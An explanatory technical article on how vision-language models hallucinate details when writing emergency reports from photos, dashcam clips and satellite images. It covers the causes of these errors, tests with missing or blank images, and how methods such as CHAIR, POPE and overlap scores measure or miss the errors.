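# Emergency Reports Written from Images by Vision-Language Models: Hallucinated Details and How to Detect Them

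## How a photograph becomes an emergency report, and how the report can go wrong

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Researchers are testing VLMs to write emergency reports. The model receives an instruction with a caller's photo, a dashcam clip or a satellite image, and writes an incident report. The report may contain hallucinations, which are statements that the image contradicts or does not support. These usually read as smoothly as the true statements around them, so a dispatcher who has the text but no time to study the image has little basis for telling them apart.

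Emergency services are at an early stage of adopting AI. Carey's *Survey* (2026) found that 42% of the centres that answer 911 calls in the United States use, pilot or evaluate it in some form. The 740 emergency communications professionals who responded wanted it to start with routine work such as transcribing calls and translation. Writing reports from pictures would be a much later step, although centres already receive pictures.

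### Where the images come from, and what the report must contain

Callers are the most direct source of images. In a growing number of US counties, dispatchers can text callers a link that opens the phone's camera (Komando, 2026, *Your 911 dispatcher may text you a link to see your emergency*). One Virginia fire crew saved about five minutes this way. Images can also come from dashcams. In *DispatchRAG*, Adhipradhana, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a dashcam clip of a crash and proposes which services to send. They envision autonomous vehicles reporting the accidents they pass, especially on rural roads where there may be nobody around to call for help.

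Social media supplies far more images but also far more noise. For the training and test collection in *DisasterVLG*, Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026) used disaster keywords to gather over 7 million images from Twitter/X. About 2 million were duplicates or near-duplicates, and only 1.2 million of the remaining 5 million passed a screen for visible disaster content. Drones and satellites photograph disasters from above. *DisasterVQA* (Al-Mohannadi, Firoz and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about disaster photographs, cites two older collections of such images: FloodNet, which has drone images of floods, and xBD, which has satellite images of damaged buildings. The viewpoint limits what any report can contain. A phone photo can show a person on a porch but not the next street. A satellite image can show which roofs are gone across a whole town, but the person would probably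 be too small to make out.

The information responders need from a report is fairly settled. The UK emergency services share incident information in a common format, JESIP's *M/ETHANE*, which covers whether this is a major incident, the exact location, the type of incident, hazards, access, the number of casualties, and which emergency services are on scene or required. The questions in *DisasterVQA* follow humanitarian frameworks and cover much of the same information. Damage to buildings and infrastructure has the most questions, followed by the type and severity of the hazard, the people and property exposed, and access.

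A photograph provides only part of the information this form needs. It often shows the type of incident and some hazards clearly, but the location is harder to determine without a sign, a landmark or the phone's coordinates. Deciding which services are required takes judgement. The hazards field covers suspected and potential hazards as well as known ones, so a model that listed only visible objects would fill it in badly. The form therefore requires some inference, and the reader must be able to distinguish inferences from observations.

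### From pixels to sentences

A caller might send a photograph of a flooded street with two half-submerged cars, one person on a porch roof and a fallen power line. A computer represents the photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour.

The model first cuts the grid into small squares, or patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical size. At that size, a photo of 1,024 by 768 pixels yields 64 × 48 = 3,072 patches. The patches don't follow the outlines of objects, so one patch may contain a piece of car door and some brown water, while the person on the roof may be spread over a few dozen.

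The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It adjusts every vector using the others, so that the vector for a patch of car roof also carries information about the water around it. Encoders are much smaller than the language models they feed into. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of openly available models from Google DeepMind in which the encoder has 150 million or 550 million parameters (the numbers set during training), while the largest model has about 31 billion.

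The language model works with vectors for words, so a third part, the connector, must convert these vectors into a form it can use. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a Chinese model family in which the connector also merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one, which would reduce 3,072 features to 768. The developers first trained only the connector, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, and then trained all the parts together.

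The results are visual tokens. A token is ordinarily the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step, and a visual token takes up a place in the input just as a word would. Developers limit the number of visual tokens because each one adds computing time. Gemma 4 allows at most 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 per image, depending on the setting. For a phone photo of 12 million pixels, that is more than 10,000 pixels per token at the highest setting and about 170,000 at the lowest. A power line a few pixels wide is a very small part of what any one token represents. Buyers of closed models may know the token limit and little else. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Google has not disclosed Gemini's architecture, though its programming interface offers 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image.

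The visual tokens and the instruction then go into the language model as one sequence, image first in the standard design that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) lays out. From here on the procedure is the same as for any chatbot. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 4), the software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and the model computes the probabilities again. Write *v* for the visual tokens, *x* for the instruction and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the report. Vo's formula for text, with the image added to the conditions, is then

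p(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *v*, *x*) = p(*y*₁ | *v*, *x*) × p(*y*₂ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

Each word therefore depends on the picture, the instruction and every word already written. Suppose the report so far reads "One person is on the porch roof, and a". Several words could come next, including "second", and the photograph is only one of the things that determine how probable each one is. No step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the picture. Some recent models, including Gemma 4, can write out their reasoning before they answer, but they produce that reasoning through the same loop.

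In one variation on this design, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no separate encoder and projects patches of 48 by 48 pixels almost directly into the language model. This saves memory but may reduce accuracy. In a comparison of small models in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a version without an encoder averaged 39.0% on visual tests, compared with 44.4% for a version with one. The gap was widest on reading documents (18.0% against 35.6%). Video also requires choosing which frames to give the model. Adhipradhana and colleagues used 16 evenly spaced frames from each dashcam clip, so anything that happened only between two of those frames was missing from the model's input.

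### Ten claims about a flooded street

Suppose that the model writes this about the caller's photo:

> (1) The street is flooded. (2) Water covers its full width. (3) Two cars are in the water, (4) both about half submerged. (5) Water surrounds a house (6) that has a porch. (7) One person is on the porch roof, (8) and a second person is beside them. (9) An ambulance is on scene. (10) A levee has failed.

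Each number marks a claim, the smallest part of a report that can be true or false by itself. The photo supports the first seven claims. Claims 8 and 9 are false because there is one person and no ambulance. Claim 10 may be true or false, and no photograph of this street could show which. The report also leaves out the fallen power line, perhaps the most important thing in the picture for a crew about to wade in.

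*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent scheme for naming such errors. Its dataset contains 20,000 texts about images, most from five VLMs and some from human writers who made mistakes on purpose. Three annotators marked the faulty words in each text. The first five rows below use the paper's five labels, which *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopted for a public contest in error detection. The last two rows are additional categories needed for emergencies.

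| Error | Meaning | On the flooded street |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Something that is not in the image | "An ambulance is on scene" |
| Mischaracterisation | Something in the image, described wrongly | "The cars are floating upside down" |
| Misreading of text | Visible text, read wrongly | The wrong name from a street sign, if there were one |
| Miscounting | The wrong number of visible items | "Three cars are in the water" |
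| Other | A hallucination that fits none of the labels above | – |
| Omission | A visible fact that matters to responders and is missing | The fallen power line |
| Unsupported inference | A hallucination about something no image could settle | "A levee has failed" |

The labels can be hard to tell apart. "A second person is beside them" is an invention, but if the model had written "two people are on the roof", an annotator could fairly have called it miscounting. The annotators most often confused invention with mischaracterisation. *SKstars at SHROOM* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) reports that invention accounts for 40.4% of the marked passages in the contest data and mischaracterisation for 44.1%. These shares should not be applied to emergency reports, because the images came from collections of trick questions and odd objects, such as three-legged cats, and for part of the data the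 researchers picked texts to even out the labels. Misreading was rare in the contest data, but it could do a lot of harm in an emergency report that relies on one street sign for the exact location.

Mickus and colleagues check whether what the model wrote is true of the image, so the five labels deliberately exclude omissions. This exclusion is reasonable for captions but a problem for incident reports, because the safest way to avoid false statements is to write very little. A report that says only "The street is flooded" can be free of hallucinations and still be nearly useless.

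Their scheme counts unsupported inference as a hallucination, since annotators had to mark any factual claim that they could not verify from the image, but it gives such inference no label of its own. It should have one, because these claims have to be checked differently. A second look at the photo is enough to rule out the ambulance, but checking the claim about the levee takes a phone call or a gauge reading. Builders of emergency systems already treat such claims separately. Adhipradhana and colleagues restrict their system's description of the crash to what is observable, and they reserve conditional wording for facts that no camera could capture, such as internal injury. Diba and colleagues, who used OpenAI's GPT-5 to annotate their images, instructed it to avoid unsupported assumptions about causes, locations, identities, injuries and intent, and to list separately what it could not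 confirm.

Mickus and colleagues told annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", which they regard as desirable. Under that rule, annotators would not mark "a levee may have failed". That wording is more honest than "a levee has failed", but a busy reader may well act on both in the same way.

All of these errors are mismatches between the text and the image. If the caller's photo were fake, or a real picture of last year's flood, a report that described it faithfully would contain no hallucination, but responders would still send a boat to a dry street. The problem in that case is the image's origin, and catching it means asking who took the picture, where and when. A detector, meaning a method that scores how likely a word, a claim or a report is to be hallucinated, could work perfectly and still miss it.

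### The basic measures

Two measures come up in almost every test. Precision is the share of flagged or stated items that are right. Recall is the share of the right items that were found. With TP for correct hits, FP for false alarms and FN for misses:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

The made-up report has a precision of 70% because seven of its ten claims are supported. Its recall depends on the reference, which is the description or list of facts used to score it. Leaving out the power line lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

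Precision or recall alone can mislead, as a test by Adhipradhana and colleagues shows. Of their 500 dashcam clips, 320 called for an ambulance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, working from the video frames and a set of dispatch rules, sent one in 491 cases and was right in 316, so its recall was 99% and its precision 64%. A rule of sending an ambulance every time, without looking at the video, would have had a recall of 100% and the same precision. Many studies combine the two numbers into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are. But Gemini's F1 score was 0.78, the same as always sending an ambulance would have got, so F1 can also mislead when most cases need the same answer.

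Detectors usually give a score instead of a yes or no. A common measure of these detectors is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucination above a random true statement. The flooded-street report has three hallucinations and seven supported claims, which makes 21 pairs of one hallucination and one supported claim. A detector that scored the hallucination higher in 18 of them would have an AUROC of 86%, while guessing gives 50%. AUROC measures only the ranking. Someone still has to choose the score at which the software raises a flag, and the precision and recall a dispatcher sees depend on that choice.

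The remaining two terms come from emergency medicine and describe errors in the decision that follows the report. Over-triage is rating an emergency as more urgent than it is, and under-triage is rating it as less urgent. Adhipradhana and colleagues apply these terms to any rating above or below the correct level on a Japanese protocol's four-level scale, which runs from non-emergency to emergency. Over-triage ties up crews that others may need, while under-triage leaves people waiting for help. The two invented details in the flooded-street report could lead to opposite errors. A dispatcher might send an extra boat for the second person, and might hold back an ambulance in the belief that one was already there.

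## Why models describe things that are not in the picture

The ambulance in the made-up flood report is an easy mistake to explain because written accounts of emergencies often mention ambulances. A language model can therefore give "An ambulance is on scene" a high probability whatever the photograph shows. To explain other hallucinations, researchers have studied visual detail that is lost or goes unused as the model turns pixels into text, errors that cluster late in long outputs, and training that rewards guessing. These causes overlap, and most experiments can show that one contributes without ruling out the others.

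### The usual companions of a scene

Researchers call what a model has learned to expect from text its language priors. Training on images might seem likely to correct them, since a model that ignores the picture will sometimes be wrong. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show why the correction can be weak. Training minimises a loss, which is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For a question *Q*, an image *V* and an answer *A*, they compare the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image:

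loss without the image − loss with the image = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the right-hand side is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose that 90% of the crash photos in a training set show an ambulance, and that it is always clear from the photo whether one is there. A model that ignored the photos and always put the chance of an ambulance at 90% would do only 0.47 bits per question worse than a perfect model. If half of the photos showed an ambulance and the model put the chance at 50%, the difference would be 1 bit. The more predictable a scene is, the less a model gains in training from using the picture.

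In *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when text and picture conflict. They had models fill the gap in sentences such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", paired with a photo in which the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. They took the cases a model got wrong from the text alone and separated those it corrected after seeing the photo from those it didn't. Even when the answer stayed wrong, four small open models correctly answered yes to questions like "Is soccer being played in the image?" 64% to 93% of the time. But they rejected false alternatives, such as the women playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% when the photo had corrected the answer.

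Fang and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up the right evidence and still write the expected word. But a tendency to agree with any question could explain part of this pattern, because the right answer was always yes to the first kind of question and always no to the second. A simpler result from the same paper is harder to attribute to this tendency. In all five models for which they tested the link, the more likely the text alone made the expected word relative to the right one, the less often the final answer was right.

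Larger models also rely on what they expect to see. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 118 photos of familiar objects and edited out a part they normally have, such as an airplane's engines. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models were right 93% to 98% of the time on the original photos. On the edited ones, accuracy ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The researchers then gave the models a simulated object detector result in which the part was correctly not found. This raised most scores, but the highest was still only 82.2%. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5.2's accuracy.

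These are hard cases that people picked by hand, and asking about a part by name suggests that it is there. Claude's low score also includes many answers of "hard to see" (39.8%), which is a milder error than "clearly visible". The questions in *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) are even more leading. The researchers erased one of two objects that usually appear together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, and in some questions asked what the wheels were made of. Qwen3.5-27B got 48.0% right and Qwen3-VL-32B, from the preceding generation, got 64.5%, so a newer model isn't automatically better at this. Neither score estimates how often a model would invent wheels when asked only to describe the photo.

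*HII-DPO* (2026) used a task closer to report writing. It removed prominent objects from photos and asked models to describe the edited photos in detail. The paper uses the term scene-conditioned hallucination for cases where a model mentions the missing object because the rest of the scene suggests it. An example would be a report that mentions an ambulance at a crash when the photo shows none. Expectations can also distort counts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five models counted the legs in images of birds and mammals with one extra leg, and averaged 2.12% accuracy.

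None of these tests can show which part of the model the expectation comes from. Airplanes without engines are rare in both photographs and text, so the encoder, too, could have learned to associate airplanes with engines.

### Details that get lost, or go unused

The encoder and the connector can lose detail before the image reaches the language model. When they reduce a photo to few visual tokens, something as thin as a fallen power line may leave hardly any trace. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zhou and colleagues included a task on counting crowded objects to expose limits in fine perception, and Qwen3.5-27B got 69.3% of it right. But a miscount could arise in the encoder or at any later point, and we can't tell which from the score.

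There is better evidence that models sometimes fail to use information that reaches the encoder. *NoLan* (2026) examined photos for which LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, had hallucinated an object. Using only the model's vision encoder, the researchers could predict with high accuracy whether the object was there.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, measured the same kind of failure in six models. For each question, software located the part of the image that mattered and blurred it. Zhang then compared the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. With *v* for the original visual tokens, *v*′ for those of the blurred image and *x* for the question, the measure is

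VSI = Σ p(*w* | *v*, *x*) × log [ p(*w* | *v*, *x*) / p(*w* | *v*′, *x*) ]

where the sum runs over every token *w* in the vocabulary. It is zero if the blur changes nothing. Depending on the model and the test set, between 40% and 97% of samples scored below 0.05. Zhang took 83 such samples and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's output. It could tell blurred images from originals 72% to 79% of the time, yet the model's most probable token changed in only 2% to 11% of them.

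Zhang interprets this as a failure to pass on information that the encoder has. I am more cautious about how much of that information is lost.

Guessing would score 50% on the classifier's task, and noticing a blur is much easier than identifying what it hides. Some answers should also stay the same when the image is blurred, because a blurred bus still looks like a bus. Answers that are less sensitive to the blur are not always more likely to be wrong. On one test of whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL-8B made more mistakes in the fifth of samples where the blur mattered least (10.5%) than in the fifth where it mattered most (0%). On a test of basic visual features, it made fewer mistakes where the blur mattered least (15%) than where it mattered most (25%).

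In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) deliberately weakened the visual features in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for it, so a weak encoder doesn't always lead to wrong text. But when the language model fills in missing information this way, it presumably sometimes adds a wrong detail.

### Why errors gather late in a description

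Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a description. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can be detected fairly well from word position alone. The usual explanation is that as the text grows, the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the picture. For example, a false "second person" in sentence two could lead to "both people are waving" in sentence four.

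Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself causes hallucinations. They had three older models describe 500 photos and recorded where in each response the hallucinated objects appeared. In one test, they then cropped each photo to about a third of its area. In another, they added two sentences describing the image to the instruction and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the responses.

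Their explanation is that a model runs out of things to describe. The description has to seem complete without repeating itself, so the model adds objects that would fit the scene. The cropping test supports this best, because a cropped photo has less in it while the instruction stays the same. The added sentences are weaker evidence against length as the cause, since they also put more text before the response.

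Zheng and colleagues also gave each photo five different instructions. About 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in only one of the five responses, so most recurred. This fits a stable association between the scene and certain objects better than a chain of accidental errors. But it does not directly test whether one error causes others. Models may mention large, obvious objects first and doubtful ones last, which would produce late errors even if no error caused another. A direct test would insert either a false sentence or a true one of the same length near the start of a report, then compare the number of errors that follow.

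### When a guess scores better than "unknown"

A model with little to go on may guess instead of writing "unknown". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training causes this guessing and that the way models are scored then preserves it.

The first half of the argument concerns the base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet had further training as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues link writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Half of the answers in this task are valid ones from the training data and half are wrong ones picked at random. The model's own probabilities serve as the judge: an answer counts as valid if its probability is above a threshold. Their main inequality is

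error rate of the writing ≥ 2 × error rate of the judging − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

Here |*V*| is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt, |*E*| is the smallest number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data at that threshold. A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |*V*| / |*E*| is about 0.5%. If the model misjudged 20% of the answers, it would write a wrong one at least 39.5% − δ of the time. Intuitively, a model that can't tell right dates from wrong ones has to spread its probability over both.

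A related result ties errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, to how rare those facts are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof makes the favourable assumption that the training data contain no errors; errors in real data would make the model do worse. The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues show that the standard training loss reduces δ, but later training can increase it again, so the inequality doesn't make hallucination inevitable. For example, a model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors but would have a large δ.

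The second half of the argument is about scoring. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

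*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The arithmetic is sound, but the claim that such benchmarks cause hallucinations to persist in finished models is an inference about how companies train them. The theory also fits some errors in an incident report better than others. Writing "A levee has failed" is a guess, much like guessing a birthday, whereas the picture shows whether an ambulance is present. For such yes-or-no questions, |*V*| / |*E*| is at least 1 and the main inequality is almost uninformative. Kalai and colleagues have a separate bound for these questions, but it shows only that the written answers can be no more accurate than the best available judge.

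Early trials with car-accident photos suggest that letting a model leave a field blank isn't always enough to stop it from inventing an answer. In *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4V to fill in a form from a photo and allowed "N/A" for missing information. The model gave a licence plate number and wrote "N/A" for the repair cost. *Gemini vs GPT-4V* (2023) reproduced that answer alongside the response from Google's Gemini Pro, which declined the task. But in *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), Gemini Pro gave the plate as 4C2R814 and the repair cost as $5,000, while GPT-4 gave 6ZRLLA and "N/A". The plates differ, so at least one of them is wrong. The $5,000 is an unsupported inference, since a photo of the outside of a car can't establish the repair cost. *Harnessing GPT-4V(ision) for Insurance* (2024) reported that GPT-4V did well on the location and extent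 of the damage but poorly on the cause of the accident and the cost. These were single examples with models that are now very old, so they don't measure current performance.

### Answers about pictures nobody sent

Leaving out the image shows what a model writes when it has no visual evidence. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them to models with no image attached. A response counted as a "mirage" if GPT-5, acting as judge, found that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas plate number, "BYR 3342", and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd.

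The prompt's instructions greatly affected how often models produced mirages, or descriptions of images they never received. When the prompt included a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. In the companies' own chat apps, the models noticed the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage. This matters for dispatch software because it would probably send the same fixed instruction with every photo, even when the upload failed.

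The invented content also tended to be bad news. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached and asked for a diagnosis, 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common diagnoses. Asking for a diagnosis makes one more likely, but Ahmed and colleagues offer a reason to expect the same with other requests: people usually take and share pictures of notable things, so a model that fills in a typical image will fill in a notable one.

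This behaviour varies widely between models. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) replaced images with black rectangles and tested nine open models on 1,000 questions each. The models properly refused to answer in 47.8% of cases. In another 28.1%, the black image clearly changed the model's probabilities and made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more likely, but the model invented an answer anyway. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper; earlier versions counted many refusals as inventions.) Size didn't help, as such inventions rose from 25.5% in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to 40.1% in the 72-billion-parameter version. The newer Qwen3-VL models, however, refused 93% to 98% of the time, which suggests that later training can largely fix the problem for blank images.

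Ahmed and colleagues point out that ordinary training data contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in training teaches a model to decline. To fix this, they trained ten open models to answer questions when given the right image and to refuse when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind. Before this training, the models answered as if the evidence were there on 45% to 88% of the blank or wrong images. Afterwards, they did so on 3% to 18%. The trained models also refused some valid images. Across four training runs of one model, the share refused ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

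The method also had a first stage, meant to penalize the model for ignoring the image, but most of the improvement came from the blank and wrong images. When the researchers trained a model on the exact penalty their theory recommends, the rate changed little. This supports their point about missing training examples more than it supports using the entropy formula to find a fix. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind as the right one, which for a dispatcher would be a photo of a different crash.

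Missing-image tests show that a model can write a convincing description from text alone. They don't measure how much of a report the model produces this way when the right photo is attached, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

### What to expect in emergency reports

Apart from the accident forms, these experiments did not test emergency reports, so what they suggest about dispatch is a prediction. The most worrying prediction concerns language priors. News photos of crashes and fires often show responders, because photographers tend to arrive with them or after them, but callers usually take their photos before anyone has arrived. If models have learned what an emergency looks like from news photos, they should be most likely to invent an ambulance when there isn't one yet. Researchers could test this by erasing ambulances from crash photos, as Guo and Zhou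 and their colleagues did with other objects, and asking for a full report instead of a yes or no.

The fallen power line could be used to test whether the encoder loses a detail or the language model fails to use it. Raising Gemma 4's limit from 70 to 1,120 visual tokens should bring the line into the report if the encoder was losing it, but should make little difference if the language model was failing to use it. A related question is how models handle blurred and dark photos, which callers will send far more often than blank ones. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) describes a suitable test for medical images, in which researchers degrade each picture step by step and count how often the model keeps answering when it could write "I don't know".

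If drift makes later text less reliable, errors in M/ETHANE reports should fall on the last fields, the number of casualties and the emergency services on scene or required, which dispatchers use to decide what to send. Shuffling the fields would show whether their position causes the errors or whether they are just harder to fill in from a photo. The guessing theory instead predicts errors in the exact location, which the form requires and a photo often can't supply.

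## How to score a report against its picture

Testing these predictions requires a way to count the errors in a report. Some methods check only whether the objects named in the text are in the picture. Others compare the text's wording or its individual claims with a reference. The choice matters because one of the best-known methods would give the flooded-street report a perfect score despite its three hallucinations.

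### Looking for the objects

That method is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It uses photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which people labelled objects of 80 kinds. Software searches a caption for words that name one of these kinds, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. An object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the photo's labels nor in the captions that people wrote for the photo. The two scores are

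CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

Lower scores are better on both measures. In the 2018 tests, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions, depending on the model, named at least one object that wasn't in the image. *THRONE* (2024), another benchmark, points out that CHAIRₛ counts a caption with five invented objects the same as a caption with one.

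The flooded-street report mentions only two of the 80 kinds of object, cars and people, and the photo shows both, so its CHAIRᵢ is zero. CHAIR ignores the ambulance and the levee because neither is on the list. It also misses the second person, because it checks which kinds of object are present, not how many there are. The list also lacks smoke, debris and power lines, so CHAIR is of limited use for emergency reports.

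Even for everyday photos, the scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the same models for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". With the second prompt, LLaVA's average length rose from 64 to 91 words and its CHAIRₛ from 32.7% to 62.7%. Longer texts leave more room for errors, but CHAIRᵢ, which adjusts for the number of objects mentioned, also rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

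The word matching also causes errors. *CLOSE* (2026), a paper on blocking hallucinated objects while a model writes, checked the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR found in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions of 500 COCO photos. In 127 cases, the software misread the text. It counted the colour orange as the fruit 80 times, and it reduced words like "seated" to "seat", which it counts as a chair. Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main results for this reason. Claude Opus 5.5 then checked the photos twice for the other 313 objects. It found 58 of them absent both times and 99 absent at least once. Many of the rest were words with another meaning, such as the "vessel" in "vessel sink", which CHAIR counts as a boat. If Claude was right, only 13% to 23% of the hallucinations CHAIR found were real.

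Scoring against a fixed list of objects can also miss errors. For 500 photos from another benchmark, AMBER, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same 312 things in Qwen3-VL-8B's descriptions as absent, and 153 of these weren't on AMBER's object list. When the researchers applied their blocking method only to listed objects, the listed hallucinations fell from 159 to 0, which would make the official score almost perfect, but the unlisted ones rose from 153 to 210.

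Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which avoids parsing captions by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" The most common version asks about three present objects and three absent ones for each photo. The absent objects are either picked at random, picked because they are the most common in the collection, or picked because they most often appear with the objects in the photo. The last method, which the researchers call adversarial, tests for the language priors that could put an ambulance in a crash report. In 2023, some models did poorly even when the absent objects were random. LLaVA answered yes 95% of the time and got 54% right.

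POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, and some of these are wrong. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) relabelled all 500 photos. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong, often because a similar object had been mislabelled, such as a scooter as a motorcycle, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by F1 score.

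Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about images quickly. Of the system's direct answers, 234 counted as wrong under POPE's original labels. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous, and 56 were still wrong. Many models already scored over 90% on both kinds of question, so Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding DASH-B, a similar test with harder questions about absent objects.

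*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that most label errors in Pascal VOC, another widely used set, were missing labels, especially for small objects. A model that correctly mentioned an unlabelled object would lose points for it. A fallen power line, for example, could go unlabelled because it is thin and easy to overlook.

POPE's main limitation for scoring reports is that it tests recognition, not writing. A model may answer "no" when asked whether a picture shows an ambulance and still put one in its report. Similarly, Fang and colleagues found that their models often recognised the right sport when asked but still wrote the wrong one. Vo notes that no single measure has become standard and researchers still report both CHAIR and POPE.

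### Comparing the wording

Overlap scores compare a text with a reference that someone has written for the same picture. They have no fixed list of objects, so they can cover smoke and power lines. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks for shared runs of words. If *p*ₙ is the share of the report's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then

BLEU-4 = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

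where *B* is a penalty for being shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the report gives a precision, dividing by the length of the reference gives a recall, and the score combines them as F1 does. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that reflects its context. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so it can give credit for synonyms.

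Suppose the reference says "One person is on the porch roof and no ambulance is on scene."

| Sentence in the report | True? | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person is on the porch roof and an ambulance is on scene. | No | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Someone is stranded on top of the porch and no paramedics have arrived. | Yes | 0 | 0.46 |

The false sentence differs from the reference by one word, and all three scores weight that word about as much as any other. BERTScore would give the true sentence more credit than the other two would, since "paramedics" and "ambulance" are related, but it would probably still rate the false one very highly.

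Rohrbach and colleagues found the same problem in real captions. For a photo of a woman on the phone, a caption that wrongly said she was on a bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, another overlap score, while one that didn't mention a bench scored 0.54. Across three captioning models, the correlation between overlap scores and the absence of hallucinated objects was only 0.17 to 0.32. Training one model to maximise CIDEr raised its score but also increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

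Researchers still use these scores for disaster reports. Tehrani, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored reports with all three in *DisasterInsight*, a benchmark for satellite images. BLEU-4 ranged from 1.8 to 19.5, while BERTScore stayed between 84 and 91 (out of 100), so a BERTScore of 84 was low for this benchmark. They warn that such scores don't fully capture factual grounding, and they inspected examples by hand for hallucinations.

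### Scoring claim by claim

Claim-level scoring judges each claim separately, and it has to check for both hallucinations and omissions. *OmniCapBench* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of video with sound, checks the output against the reference to penalise hallucinations and the reference against the output to penalise omissions. If only omissions were penalised, a model could score well by listing everything that might be there.

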